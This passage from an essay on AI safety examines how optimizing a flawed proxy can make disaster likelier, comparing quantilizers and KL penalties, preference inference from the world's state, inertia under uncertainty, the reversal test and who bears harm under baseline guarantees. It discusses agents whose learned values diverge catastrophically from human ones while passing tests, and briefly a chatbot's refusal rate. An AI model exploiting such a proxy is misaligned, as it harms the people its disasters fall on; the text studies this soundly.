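The theorem doesn't give a way to find λ, and it doesn't cover every proxy. The average can also improve while disaster becomes more likely. Suppose the baseline chooses a good plan (worth 1) half the time, a disaster (worth −1) once in 1,000 times, and a useless plan (worth 0) the rest of the time. The proxy scores the good and useless plans correctly but gives the disaster a 2.

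| λ | Average proxy score | Average true value | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 2.2% |
| 6 | 1.44 | 0.11 | 45% |
| 8 | 1.86 | −0.71 | 86% |

At λ = 2.5 the true value is close to its peak, but the disaster is already 22 times as likely as under the baseline. The proxy score rises in every row, so a designer who sees only that score can't tell when to stop. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 does better here, with an average value of 0.996 and a 0.2% chance of disaster. If someone has measured the baseline's disaster rate, the designer also knows the upper limit on the quantilizer's rate in advance.

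Cross and colleagues also recommend limiting optimization, and mention quantilizers. They don't want to rely on testing alone because, as their other theorems show, a catastrophic value function in a continuous world can pass any test that tolerates even a small chance of disagreement. It can match human values everywhere except in a narrow spike around the worst state. In another version, the agent cares about everything that people care about but makes different trade-offs. For example, a restaurant agent that values both meals served and customer satisfaction might give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that such value functions exist, not that training is likely to produce them, and they call the spike unnatural.

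A safer starting distribution can help when optimization is limited, but it can't prevent catastrophe as they define it, because their definition lets optimization grow without limit and gives every state some starting probability. One of their optimizers makes the probability of state x proportional to p(x)exp(k g(x)), where p is the starting distribution and k now measures optimizing power. The same formula describes training with a KL penalty of weight β, where k = 1/β.

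Suppose signallers let both trains go straight, the best setting, 90% of the time and cause the crash once in 100,000 times. The agent values the crash 0.1 more than the best setting, so the two become equally likely when the optimization strength k reaches 10 ln(90,000), or about 114. If the signallers were 100,000 times less likely to cause the crash, this would happen when k reached about 229. The safer baseline therefore only doubles the optimization that the system can tolerate, whereas it would lower a quantilizer's limit on the chance of a crash by a factor of 100,000.

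### Preferences in the state of the world

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that inaction is an appealing baseline because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so acting is more likely to spoil it than doing nothing. They also use the world's state as evidence of what people want.

If a vase in the middle of a busy room is intact, the people who live there have probably been avoiding it. Suppose it would survive 95% of the time if they cared about it and 20% of the time if they didn't. Starting from even odds, finding it intact raises the probability that they care to 83%. Shah and colleagues' algorithm applies similar reasoning to many features at once. It chooses reward weights θ to maximize

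p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(trajectory | θ),

where the sum covers every past trajectory that ends in the state s₀ that the robot finds. The algorithm assumes that the person, Alice, usually picks actions that lead to more reward. The robot then maximizes a combination of the inferred reward and the reward that the designer wrote down.

"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" compared a reward inferred from the starting state with two impact penalties in small grid worlds. One penalized any difference from the starting state, and its agent broke a moving toy train to keep it in place. The other penalized options lost relative to doing nothing, and its agent left the train alone. When the written reward was zero, neither penalty led the agent to pick apples, although a basket of apples suggested that the human, Alice, wanted more. The inferred reward led the agent to pick apples and, in another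 test, to replace the train's battery without instructions.

The robot failed when the vase was far from any route that Alice would have taken. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing about her preference and broke the vase. Both penalties protected the vase. The robot also avoided the vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she would have broken the vase.

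The state of the world can therefore supply some of the knowledge the designer lacks. In these tests, however, the robot already knew how its environment worked, and the researchers chose the relevant features by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* uses learned features to extend the idea beyond grid worlds. Shah and colleagues also point out that the method wouldn't infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because human actions didn't put it there.

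Armstrong and Mindermann showed that inferring preferences from behaviour requires normative assumptions. One such assumption is that Alice mostly gets what she wants, but it can be wrong. If a tenant can't afford to treat a mouldy wall, an algorithm that overestimates her options will infer that she doesn't mind the mould. An impact penalty measured from the present state discourages removing the mould without inferring anything about her.

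### Uncertainty as a reason to stay put

A designer might favour the status quo even without evidence that it is good, because the alternatives are uncertain. Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) proposed a theory of this kind for uncertainty that no single set of probabilities can describe. The decision-maker considers many possible sets and prefers one option to another only if it is better on average under all of them, so some pairs of options can't be ranked. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that people leave the status quo only for an alternative they prefer to it. Maximizing the worst-case lead over a baseline similarly keeps the baseline unless an alternative is better under every reward hypothesis.

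Inertia prevents a decision-maker from drifting to an option that is worse under every hypothesis. Suppose option A is worth 4 under one hypothesis and 1 under another, B is worth 1 and 4, and C is worth 3 and 0. Someone who moves freely between options they can't rank might go from A to B and then from B to C, which is worse than A under both hypotheses. With inertia, they stay at A. But if they had started at B, they would have stayed there. Inertia makes a series of choices consistent, but it isn't evidence that the starting point was good. It can also block a change that is better under every hypothesis but one, even if that one is far-fetched.

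The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a different problem in *Laws of Fear* (2005). A strong precautionary principle forbids anything that might cause serious harm, but leaving things as they are might also cause serious harm, so the principle forbids every option. It seems to give useful advice only when people overlook some risks, often those of inaction. A good reply is to reserve precaution for catastrophes, and Sunstein accepts a limited principle of this kind. Worst-case reasoning can then distinguish between options if only some of them could end in catastrophe.

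### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, argue that people often favour the status quo for no good reason. One study they review asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose their current combination and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable one that another group had. In that second group, 58.3% chose their current combination and 5.8% chose the more reliable one. This is a problem for certifying baselines, because the people who judge whether a baseline is tolerable may just be used to it.

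The reversal test applies when someone thinks increasing some quantity would be bad. Bostrom and Ord ask whether decreasing it would be good. If that would be bad too, the person should explain why the present level is better than those on either side, since few levels are. For example, suppose a chatbot refuses 4% of medical questions, and its developer believes refusing 3% or 5% would be worse. The developer needs a reason to prefer 4% other than that it is the current rate.

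Bostrom and Ord consider several possible reasons, mostly about enhancing human intelligence. One is that evolution has already found the best level of intelligence. This resembles the argument that people have already optimized the world, and it has similar weaknesses. Evolution adapted humans to conditions and trade-offs that have since changed, may never have produced something better, and favours reproduction over welfare. Similarly, a hospital's routines may date from when tests were slow, may save money that is no longer short, may have survived because nobody tried an alternative, or may suit the staff better than the patients.

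Another reason to favour the status quo is the expense and disruption of changing, which can justify keeping a worse system. A third is risk, which is the reason closest to pessimism. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertain changes can also turn out better than expected, so uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains.

That reply works well for a change that someone picks in advance. But an optimizer tends to pick a change that it has overestimated, so the chosen change can be bad on average even if a typical change isn't. Bostrom and Ord also concede that their test is less decisive for very large changes, which a powerful optimizer may well choose. So the test is a strong objection to freezing one quantity at its present level, but a weak one to distrusting extreme plans.

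They extend the test with a story in which a poison in the water supply lowers everyone's intelligence. A safe therapy can permanently raise intelligence by the same amount, so people should use it. Years later the poison disappears, and intelligence begins to rise above its original level. Adding more poison to stop this would be absurd. But the result is the same as if people had used the therapy without being poisoned, which suggests that enhancement would have been good then too.

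In the story, "the status quo" can mean either the present level of intelligence (the starting-state baseline) or whatever happens if nobody intervenes (the inaction baseline). Penalising every deviation from the starting state favours using the therapy, but later it also favours adding poison. Penalising every deviation from the inaction baseline lets intelligence rise once the poison disappears, but it discourages using the therapy. Neither baseline matches Bostrom and Ord's judgement at both stages.

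### Who bears the harm that counts as zero

Under a guarantee measured from a baseline, a loss counts only when someone does worse than the baseline, so harm that people already suffer counts as zero. Suppose 80% of a hospital's 900 majority patients recover, but only 40% of its 100 minority patients do, because doctors often miss the disease in minority patients. The table shows two possible replacements for the doctors' current policy.

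| Policy | Majority recovery rate | Minority recovery rate | Total recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current doctors | 80% | 40% | 760 |
| System A | 79% | 60% | 771 |
| System B | 84% | 10% | 766 |

Both systems satisfy a relative guarantee based on average recovery, even though System B makes the worst-off patients much worse off. Requiring that neither group does worse rules out System B, but it also rules out System A, under which 20 more minority patients and nine fewer majority patients would recover. If current practice is the default, continuing it harms nobody by definition, although 40 more minority patients would recover if their rate matched the majority's. A designer could instead require a minimum recovery rate for every group, but the hospital's records don't determine what that minimum should be, so someone would have to choose it.

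Inferring preferences from the state of the world raises the same issue when many people share that world. A house may show what its owner wants but little about what the cleaner wants. A motorway through a poor district shows that someone had the power to build it there, but it doesn't show that the residents agreed. The drivers stuck behind stationary Waymo cars in San Francisco hadn't chosen the cars' fallback either.

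The people who fare worst under a baseline may notice harms that its designers have overlooked. Designers could ask them whether they would accept the baseline if someone proposed it today as a new policy. Their answers would be evidence about whether it is tolerable, although people who have lived with a bad arrangement for years may have grown used to it.
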